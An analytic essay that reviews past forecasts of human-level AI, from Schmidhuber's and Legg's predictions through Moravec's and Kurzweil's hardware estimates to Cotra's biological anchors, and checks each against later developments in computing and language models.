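The commercial half of the forecast seems to have come true about five years early. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI achievements in 2026 includes translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting repairs for them. Most people could do neither, though a sceptic could still question whether AI's achievements span enough domains to count as "many".

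The gap between the mathematical ideal and practical deep learning has not closed. Schmidhuber expected it to do so within 25 years, and twenty years later Genewein and colleagues describe it as an open problem. Machines became commercially useful anyway, so the rest of his forecast did not require the gap to close.

Schmidhuber's practical judgement was better than his reading of the theory. He was right to expect that progress would depend on neural networks that process sequences. The learning method he rated most highly, long short-term memory (LSTM), is a neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next, and it became the standard tool for speech and translation in the 2010s. He was not a neutral observer, since AIXI and LSTM both came from his own institute.

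Schmidhuber was wrong about what would replace the LSTM. He dismissed networks that process a fixed window of recent input because a short window misses distant connections and a long one needs too many adjustable parameters. The transformer, which replaced the LSTM, processes a fixed window. It applies the same parameters at every position, so a longer window needs more computation but hardly any extra parameters.

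The year 2031 also came from outside the theory. It is the centenary of Gödel's paper, and Schmidhuber was looking 25 years ahead. Many forecast dates are likewise just the end of the period that somebody asked about.

### The Omega point

In the same chapter, Schmidhuber listed great turning points in human history and argued that the intervals between them, measured in 80-year lifetimes, keep halving and converge on an "Omega point" at about 2040.

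| Lifetimes before Omega | Approximate date | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans begin to spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China |
| 4 | 1720 | The Enlightenment and the first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines and cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Spacecraft and commercial computers |
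| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Many computers exceed the brain's raw power |
| 1/8 | 2030 | Perhaps runaway self-improvement |

The arithmetic is the same as in Solomonoff's growth equations, but Solomonoff proposed a mechanism for the acceleration. Schmidhuber had only the pattern.

Schmidhuber raised the best objections himself. He noted that he was born in 1963 and wanted to see the Omega point, so he might have picked the history that suited him. He also suggested that people and history books may give equal space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they go. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), his companion paper, ends its abstract by asking whether the apparent convergence comes entirely from the way people remember.

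That explanation is very plausible. Anyone who divides the past into periods, each twice as long as the one after it, and then names the most important event in each will find history speeding up towards the present. A scholar using the same method in 1500 could have made history converge on the early sixteenth century, with printing, gunpowder and the voyages to America as the final steps. The list is therefore almost no evidence for the 2040 forecast.

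Schmidhuber asked whether practical versions of his "Gödel machine" would start runaway self-improvement in 2030. A Gödel machine is a program that searches for mathematical proofs about its own code and rewrites itself only when it has proved that the change will increase its future reward. Today's self-improving systems mostly try a change and measure the result, which is much easier than proving anything about the change.

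### Legg's reasons

Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) gave the most precise forecast of the period. His mode for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, his mean was 2028, and his 90% interval ran from 2018 to 2036. He was then studying neuroscience at University College London, and the next year he co-founded DeepMind.

The fastest supercomputers had improved exponentially for fifty years, and Legg expected them to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, because it speeds up the search for algorithms and makes inefficient ones usable.

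Legg looked to the brain for the algorithms, because he thought it resembled a sensible AGI design with two main parts. One part learns from rewards by a process close to temporal-difference learning, in which a learner keeps comparing its latest estimate of future reward with its previous one and adjusts for the difference. Experts told Legg that they already had a good idea of how this system worked and would understand it within ten years.

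Legg called the cortex, which builds up a model of the world, "the really tough nut to crack". He doubted that neuroscientists could help much with it for at least five years. He guessed instead that machine learning would produce a substitute within ten years, and named deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) among the candidates.

Legg does not use AIXI in this argument, and he derived no dates from its formula or theorems. He wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for ten years, so he began doing so at about the time AIXI was introduced, several years before his thesis. In his London talk two months earlier, he did cite MC-AIXI, a working program, as an example of progress in algorithms, but it was one of several pieces of evidence.

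The reasons he did give have held up well. The fastest computer of 2020 managed about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and one passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, two years later than he predicted. His figure for 2030 looks too high, since the leading machine was still below 2 × 10¹⁸ in 2025. He also noticed in 2009 that graphics cards could train deep belief networks about a hundred times faster than ordinary processors, and graphics cards went on to make the deep learning breakthrough of 2012 possible.

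Legg's guess about the cortex was even better. By 2019, large transformers could write passable text. They were, in his phrase, "hierarchical temporal generative models", although he had not listed the method that succeeded. It is debatable whether they fill the role of a cortex, but he predicted the right kind of system and was nearly right about the year.

Neuroscience helped less than Legg expected. When a reader asked what it had to offer, he replied that each fact about the brain is a hint that narrows the search for a working design. The hints about reward learning were sound, and companies now use rewards to train language models, but engineers added this training to a predictor whose design takes little from the cortex.

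### The median hidden in the forecast

On the last day of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. That is enough to recover his median, which he did not give. For any log-normal,

$$\text{median}=\text{mode}^{1/3}\times\text{mean}^{2/3}$$

The mode is 13 years after the start of 2012, and the mean is 16 years after it. The median is therefore 13^(1/3) × 16^(2/3), or 14.9 years, which puts it at about the end of 2026. (If "2025" and "2028" mean the middle of those years, the median falls in mid-2027.) The probability reaches 57% by the start of 2028.

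Legg's forecasts of 2009 and December 2011 gave 2028 as the mean, though people often restate his forecast as "50% by 2028". He did give 2028 as his 50% date in a 2011 emailed questionnaire, and he has used it since, but those answers describe a different distribution.

| When | What Legg said | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% interval 2018–2036 | 5% chance of arrival after 2036 |
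| Questionnaire, 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | 10% chance of arrival after 2050 |
| End of 2011 | Log-normal, mode 2025, mean 2028 | Median about end of 2026, 90% interval about 2020–2039 |

The three versions give very similar middle dates but different late ones. This is common when people turn a rough belief into numbers, and is a good reason not to read much into the exact end of his 2009 interval.

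### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, argued in a reply to the 2009 post that the interval was too narrow. He asked whether most people of similar ability and knowledge would make similar predictions. If they wouldn't, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why the others had reached different conclusions before he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window.

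Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he conceded that they were quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then pointed to Josh Tenenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an expert in both AI and the mind who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg wrote. He added that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to contribute much, but admitted that he hadn't had a lot of exposure to it.

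Shulman had the stronger argument. If Legg had thought that he and the dissenters were equally likely to be judging the evidence correctly, and if they had put only 30% on the same window, he should have lowered his own probability from about 90% to 60%. To stay near 90%, he had to be almost certain that the dissenters were wrong, and his low opinion of a field he barely knew was a weak basis for that.

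AGI may well arrive within Legg's window, which runs until 2036. His dates would then be right, but that wouldn't answer Shulman's objection. Someone who had given the window a 60% probability would also have been right, and one event can't show which level of confidence the evidence in 2009 justified.

### The proto-AGI and the Halloween scenario

Legg also made predictions that are easier to check. At the end of 2011, he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

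At the end of 2019, researchers had learning systems for each of these abilities but had not combined them. The closest match was Gato, a single neural network that Legg's own company, DeepMind, presented in 2022. Gato could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. If Gato counts, Legg's predicted date was about two and a half years too early, a small error for an eight-year prediction.

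Legg ended his London talk of 31 October 2009 with a scenario for the early 2020s. According to Wood, he assumed that desktop computers would reach a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second), that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep networks, and that they would understand the brain's reward learning fairly well. Many groups would then work on brain-like designs. Some would get promising results and gain access to the largest computers, which would be about a thousand times faster than a desktop. A program almost at human level might suddenly surpass it. Legg expected that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then, meaning no established way to make such a machine safe however intelligent it became.

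The early 2020s passed without a sudden jump. Companies did move promising methods to very large computers, but in stages, releasing a series of models along the way. Legg was right that safety theory would not be ready. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, wrote in 2026 that the known solutions for keeping a machine correctable are largely theoretical, and that turning them into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems remains an open challenge. They assume in their analysis that someone will solve the problem, but warn that this is by no means certain.

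In this part of the scenario, Legg correctly judged that capabilities would advance faster than safety. He only had to compare their rates of progress, which he could do without knowing when AGI would arrive.

### Minimal AGI, and why an unchanged date is news

By December 2025 Legg had divided his target into stages. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives his definitions. *Minimal AGI* is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. *Full AGI* can do everything human minds can, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

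He also proposed a test in which a system would first have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then spend months looking for a weakness, and it would qualify only if they found none. A system that excelled at mathematics could still fail because it couldn't read a clock.

In late November 2026, as Digg reported, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

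Legg's date for AGI has hardly changed since 2009, but to keep it for fifteen years he had to become steadily more confident about the years that were left. If AGI has not arrived by late November 2026, the probabilities for all the earlier years drop out of his 2011 log-normal, which then gives only about a 15% chance of arrival before 2028. His actual figure was more than four times as high. The same calculation for December 2025 gives between 26% and 37%, depending on whether "by 2028" includes that year, and he said 50%. Most of his added confidence must have come from the progress of AI since 2011, because the old curve doesn't account for it.

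The comparison assumes that "roughly human level" in 2009 meant the same as minimal AGI does now. If it meant something closer to full AGI, Legg's forecast has moved later. Minimal AGI at the end of 2027 would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033, which is later than the mode and mean of his 2009 forecast but still inside its interval.

### Does pretraining approximate universal prediction?

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and thirteen colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, concedes that Universal AI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. It adds that someone may build a superintelligent machine before theory and practice come together. Legg and Hutter helped to create the theory and have reason to credit it with modern AI's progress, so the concession is strong evidence that builders did not mainly rely on it.

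Genewein and colleagues also argue that the theory explains why the current approach works. In their view, *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, approximates universal prediction, and the approximation improves as the network grows.

The argument rests on the same result about well-trained predictors that Li and Teng start from. For example, a network might be trained to predict sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a different unknown bias, with every bias equally common. After seven heads in ten flips, the prediction with the lowest average error is a 2/3 chance of heads. A well-trained network will give that answer without changing its weights, because training has already built the rule for learning about a new coin into them.

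If random computer programs replace the coins, the best predictor becomes Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran randomly generated programs on a universal computer, with limits on length and running time, and trained networks on the output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they generated them in a different way, which raised the yield of interesting ones 137-fold, and proved that the method remained universal.

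Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on this material also improved at other tasks. In a separate experiment, the largest networks matched context tree weighting on data for which it is the best possible predictor. Standard networks had therefore learned to predict this data as well as the predictor inside MC-AIXI. But Grau-Moya and colleagues' proof that their networks would converge on Solomonoff's rule assumes that the networks can represent the rule and that training will find it. They call these assumptions unrealistic.

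The hardest step is from random programs to human writing. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) offers two kinds of evidence for it. Networks trained on text can compress other kinds of data competitively, which suggests that they have learned more than facts about language. A network trained on chess can evaluate positions it has never seen, which it couldn't do from memory alone.

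They also report evidence against it. An ideal statistician's forecast should not drift in a predictable direction, since any foreseeable change should already be part of the forecast. Tests found that leading language models systematically violate this rule. Genewein and colleagues answer that the theory describes perfectly trained networks, and real ones fall short. That is a fair reply, but no violation could count against the theory if all of them were attributed to imperfect training.

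Hector Zenil and colleagues tested the comparison directly in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They tried 26 versions of language models on streams of digits from a set of 177,591 simple programs, and compared them with a crude predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture of hypotheses that gives this predictor a tenth of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it, however long the stream. Every model exceeded that limit. After 24 digits, the best was 4.5 bits behind the predictor, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

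Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the crude predictor. A true mixture would do the same if it gave that predictor a weight between about 1 in 130 and 1 in 8,000. Some of the other models kept falling further behind, which a true mixture with any fixed weight on the predictor could not do.

This is good evidence that those models don't follow Solomonoff's rule, but weaker evidence against the claim in *From AGI to ASI*. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, and streams of digits from tiny programs are rare in human writing. Poor results on such streams are unsurprising given what Li and Teng proved about rare tasks.

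However, that defence limits what the theory can predict. If a model's ability on a task depends on how common similar tasks were in its training, then what it can do depends on the mix of human writing it was trained on, not on Solomonoff's weights. The theory can explain why a network trained to predict varied data learns general methods, but it can't predict which tasks the network will be good at, and forecasters need to know that.

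AIXI combines prediction with planning, so even a perfect predictor would be only half of it. Records of what other people did can also mislead a machine that has to act. Suppose a model learns from medical notes that doctors give a certain drug after a positive test, but the notes leave out the test. If the model prescribes the drug, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the test was positive. Genewein and colleagues list this kind of self-delusion among the weaknesses of the current approach. They leave open how far training with rewards and adding search make up for the missing planning, and they say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

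Some projects have started from the theory. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has paid people for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia, on the principle that good compression requires good prediction and therefore intelligence. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) credits the prize as the original inspiration for its system, which attempts the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles by using a neural network to approximate the best possible compression.

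The prize is also the best evidence that the theory could have helped a forecaster, because it singled out predicting ordinary text as a route to AI long before language models were useful. However, its rules count the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file. This is correct in theory, but it rules out networks of many gigabytes. A forecaster who followed the prize would have watched the right task, but mostly through entries far too small to show what large networks could do. The theory also did not specify how large a network had to be before predicting text made it useful for other work.

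## Forecasts from computing power, from Moravec to biological anchors

Universal AI does not specify how much computation an intelligent machine needs. Some forecasters assumed it would need about as much as a brain, estimated that amount, and predicted when a computer that powerful would be cheap enough to use. They expected the right programs to follow, because researchers with enough computing power could find them by trial and error.

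### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to this view as a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, when the laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser was John McCarthy, who had co-proposed the Dartmouth meeting. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

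Moravec first estimated the brain's power by counting its switching operations, which gave about 10¹² a second, a million times the computing power AI researchers had. In an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that engineers could close this gap in ten years with a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, but nobody started one.

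For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he tried a more careful method. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

This was about the speed of a Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time. Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ for the whole brain, which *The Universal Robot* equated to ten thousand Crays. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

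The supercomputer Moravec had forecast for 2010 arrived early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec's 2010 date was for the hardware, though some later writers give it as his date for machine intelligence. He expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, or by about 2038.

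Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, scaled up from the retina by volume instead. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate rose to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He checked this figure against Deep Blue's chess matches with Kasparov. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or a thirtieth of a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured what fraction Kasparov used.

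Moravec based the date on the price of computing. By his figures, the computation available for a given price rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, then doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He judged the personal computers of 1999 a million times too weak. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings, or until 2019 at the faster pace and 2029 at the slower one.

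This forecast was good. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for about $1,600 that could do about 8 × 10¹³ floating-point operations a second. The comparison is loose, because a graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose computer Moravec had in mind. In *Rise of the Robots*, he allowed more time for intelligence itself, expecting machines to start rivalling people by 2050.

### Why the ideas would follow

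Moravec attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions a second, because research groups bought more and cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones. On this account, the early forecasters' ideas had never had a fair test.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that Moravec's best examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they obviously needed fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were hard because of how much knowledge a program needed, and faster machines would not necessarily help with those.

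Moravec replied that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" at the time. He expected trial and error to supply the programs, because evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments and engineers had already repeated much of that work.

He also offered a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer that does 10⁸ instructions a second, and computing power doubles every year at the same cost. The computers reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second in year 20, and AI arrives. If the researchers' employer fires half of them and spends the savings on computers, the date moves to year 19, provided the remaining 500 can make all the same discoveries in time. With ten researchers, each using a $10 million machine, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error.

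Moravec had calculated when the necessary hardware would be available but assumed when the ideas would be ready. Hanson noticed that the model had no figure for how many discoveries AI needed, or for how fast a given number of researchers with given machines would make them. If extra workers were always equally useful, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

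Language models later settled much of the argument about knowledge in Moravec's favour, because they learned it from text rather than from rules written by people. This learning took far more computation than the early researchers had.

The brain estimate was also uncertain. In the same exchange, the researcher Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. At one doubling a year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years. Forecasting from an exponential trend is attractive because even large errors in the target have a modest effect on the date, as long as the trend continues.

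### Kurzweil's 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by around 2020. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes a hundred trillion connections computing at once, so his total works out to 200 calculations a second for each connection.

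Kurzweil believed that the price of computing was falling at an accelerating rate. His 2005 book has a formula for it, in *SingularityisNear Appendix* (2005), where *S* is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys in year *Y*:

$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,(20.40/6.00)^{(Y-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

The formula's exponent grows exponentially, so it gives annual growth of 18% in 1900 and 84% in 2005. The formula reaches 10¹⁶, the book's lower estimate for the brain, in 2023.

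By 2022, hardware was six or seven years behind his curve. The formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second for $1,000 that year, roughly a hundred times what the Nvidia card delivered for the money. Moravec's less ambitious target was much closer to what hardware delivered.

Kurzweil called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and thought the software mattered more. He expected researchers to have largely mastered the software by 2029, mainly by scanning the brain in detail and copying its methods. He cited the Human Genome Project, which looked impossibly slow at first but finished on time because sequencing speed doubled every year. But the article includes no measurement of how fast understanding of the brain was improving, so the 2029 date does not follow from the price curve.

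If human-level AI arrives by 2029, which is still possible, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about how it would be built. He mentioned neural networks that learn from examples as one way to create the software, but he expected the successful method to be copying the brain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the speed a computer would need to *run* a mind. A system that learns also needs training, which depends on the total number of operations. Moravec's $1,000 machine, at 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 300 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Moravec foresaw this and expected factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful, then copy the results into ordinary machines.

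In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when a project would be able to afford to train a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, explains her method in a guide.

She began by estimating the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods. Nobody knew this figure, so she used six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", and gave each a weight.

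| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain uses in growing up, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
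| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The three horizon anchors account for most of the weight. They rest on a simple product:

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

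Cotra took the first term from the brain and the last from scaling laws. The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate when a model learns to predict the next word, but each result might take months when it learns to run a company. The plausible values ran from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra considered this the largest uncertainty in the report.

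She then estimated how much compute a project could afford. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together, these trends would make the largest affordable training run about 2.5 times as effective each year.

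Combining the two halves gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, with about a 15% chance by 2030 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Her main reason was that she had been requiring a more capable model than necessary. She now thought a model that could do most of the work of AI research would soon lead to models that could do everything else, and that it might need only short-horizon training. She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed.

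### Passing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, then over about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, it does

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

At the prices Cotra used, this would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She thought that was far too low, because if it were enough, a rich company would already have paid it. She also noted that human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterpart, and that neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. So she multiplied the estimate by about 1,000, then ruled out the lowest values, which brought the median to around 10²⁸.

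Google's language model PaLM passed the unadjusted figure in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By 2025 the largest runs had reached roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 500 times the compute a human brain uses in childhood and youth. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

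PaLM clearly did not match an adult, so a brain's lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. But equal totals of computation don't imply equal learning, because PaLM spread its computation over far more text than a person reads. It used about 3 × 10¹² FLOP on each fragment of text. A person reading three or four words a second, with a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, uses about a hundred times as much on each word.

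*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, a 2021 essay, argues instead that it is no surprise 10²⁴ FLOP has not been enough if human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is very unlike those of current neural networks and that nobody has discovered yet. The essay also rejects Cotra's factor of 1,000, a penalty for inefficient technology, because the estimate of 10¹⁵ already translates the brain into computer operations and the penalty would count the same thing twice.

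On those assumptions, training would plausibly cost less than $10 million, and working systems could appear within ten years of the discovery. Hardware would already be powerful enough, so a forecaster would learn nothing from further increases in compute. The same evidence can therefore suggest either that a mind needs much more computation than a brain uses or that the field lacks a necessary idea.

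### The term that moved the date

Cotra's model relies on uncertain assumptions about algorithms in several places. Its horizon lengths depend on how future systems will learn, and it assumes that the methods of 2020 would work with enough compute. But the most damaging error was in its estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match one program's performance halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a gain of 1.7 times a year. She expected slower progress on a transformative model, because researchers could not practise on one directly, and used a gain of roughly 1.3 times a year.

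*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this with Epoch AI's later estimate of a threefold improvement each year. The image study had measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Progress at the frontier was much faster.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. It keeps Cotra's assumptions about price and spending and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards. The dates are when a project could first afford the amount of computation in each anchor's median estimate.

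| Anchor | 1.3 times a year | 1.7 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 2026 | before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2034 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2039 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2054 | 2044 | 2036 |
| Evolution | 2070 | 2055 | 2041 |

The full model gives each anchor a wide range, limits how far algorithms can improve, and has a later median than this version suggests, but the effect is the same. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it in 2025, the result was 2030.

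Cotra's other trends held up well. Her assumptions about price and spending imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is very close to what happened. Part of the agreement must be luck, though, given her mistake about the price in 2020.

The figure of 3 times a year is still disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects claims of exponential gains in training efficiency. It attributes much of the improvement to better data and to engineering work that suits one set of machines and can yield only limited gains. If that is right, the fast column in the table may describe the past few years better than the next ten.

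*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, predicted hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Putting their forecasts into Cotra's model also changed its output substantially, even though her anchors stayed the same. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s, and recommend that independent groups test the assumptions.

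### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that the whole approach was mistaken. In his view, the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they know very little about the other two.

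The brain doesn't show how much computing power machine intelligence needs, because it computes so differently from a chip. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do billions of things at once, while a chip performs billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but generally not the reverse, so a chip can use methods that a brain cannot.

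The essay on the lifetime anchor gives the example of thirty neurons wired in a loop, which can produce a steady rhythm. Simulating every neuron and connection would take many operations, but a programmer who understood the circuit could replace it with a single line of code that calculates a sine wave. Similarly, someone who understood intelligence that well might need far less compute than a brain uses, and someone who understood it badly might need far more, so the brain's figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

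Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the method on more modest grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, as a way to limit the plausible dates. Training one enormous model is a crude way to get AI, and a cleverer method would only bring it sooner, so the date when such training becomes affordable is a rough latest date for AI.

This answers Yudkowsky only in part, because the anchors can't rule out an early arrival, the risk he cared about most. *Biological Anchors* reports that he expected AI sooner than Cotra did, though he offered few numbers. He reasoned that if deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find something better before then.

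Events since 2021 have supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. No new approach has replaced deep learning, and its progress has been fairly smooth, as Cotra assumed. The forecast date has moved earlier, as Yudkowsky expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* adds that the strange anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor based on a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the result.

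But that defence depends on the middle anchors being about right, and nobody can check them until transformative AI arrives. In the table, the lifetime and evolution anchors are 43 years apart at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. Faster progress narrows this range but doesn't show which anchor is correct.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives historical reasons to expect ideas to follow hardware. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, programs designed to capture how masters think lost to programs that used large-scale search. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play won twenty years later. Speech recognition and computer vision also moved from hand-built descriptions of sounds and shapes to statistical learning.

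Sutton thought that researchers kept making the mistake of building knowledge into their systems because it helps at once and is satisfying, even though it later limits progress. Since the price of computation keeps falling, he recommended search and learning, which continue to improve as computing power grows.

His examples are persuasive, though he chose them after the results were known. Many general methods have used a lot of computation without achieving much, and a forecaster can't use the lesson to tell in advance which one will work. The lesson also contains no date, because it has no estimate of how much computation a given ability needs.

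Some evidence suggests that progress in ideas depends partly on hardware. Epoch AI's guide notes that many successful deep learning designs were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test, and that small experiments would not have revealed their value. So cheap hardware can bring forward both the hardware date and the ideas date, an effect the simple bottleneck formula leaves out.

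Sutton doubts the common view that language models are the best example of the bitter lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computation but pointed out that they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge from text. By his standard, they may be a very large case of building in what people already know. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

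### Would a theorist have done better?

Solomonoff and Moravec published their forecasts only three years apart but disagreed about whether the main thing missing was a general theory or computing power. Solomonoff thought $10 million would buy a brain's computing power in 1985, while Moravec's estimate implied that it bought only about a ten-thousandth of that. If Solomonoff had accepted Moravec's estimate and kept his own assumption that prices would halve every four years, he would have expected $10 million to buy a brain's computing power in about 2038. Hardware would then have been the bottleneck, and his dates for a general theory would have made little difference to his forecast.

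Moravec was closer to the truth. A Cray-2 running at 10⁹ operations a second would have needed about 80 million years to train PaLM. Even if Solomonoff had known how to build a language model in 1985, he could not have trained a useful one. A much more efficient algorithm might exist, as Yudkowsky believes, but nobody has found one in the forty years since.

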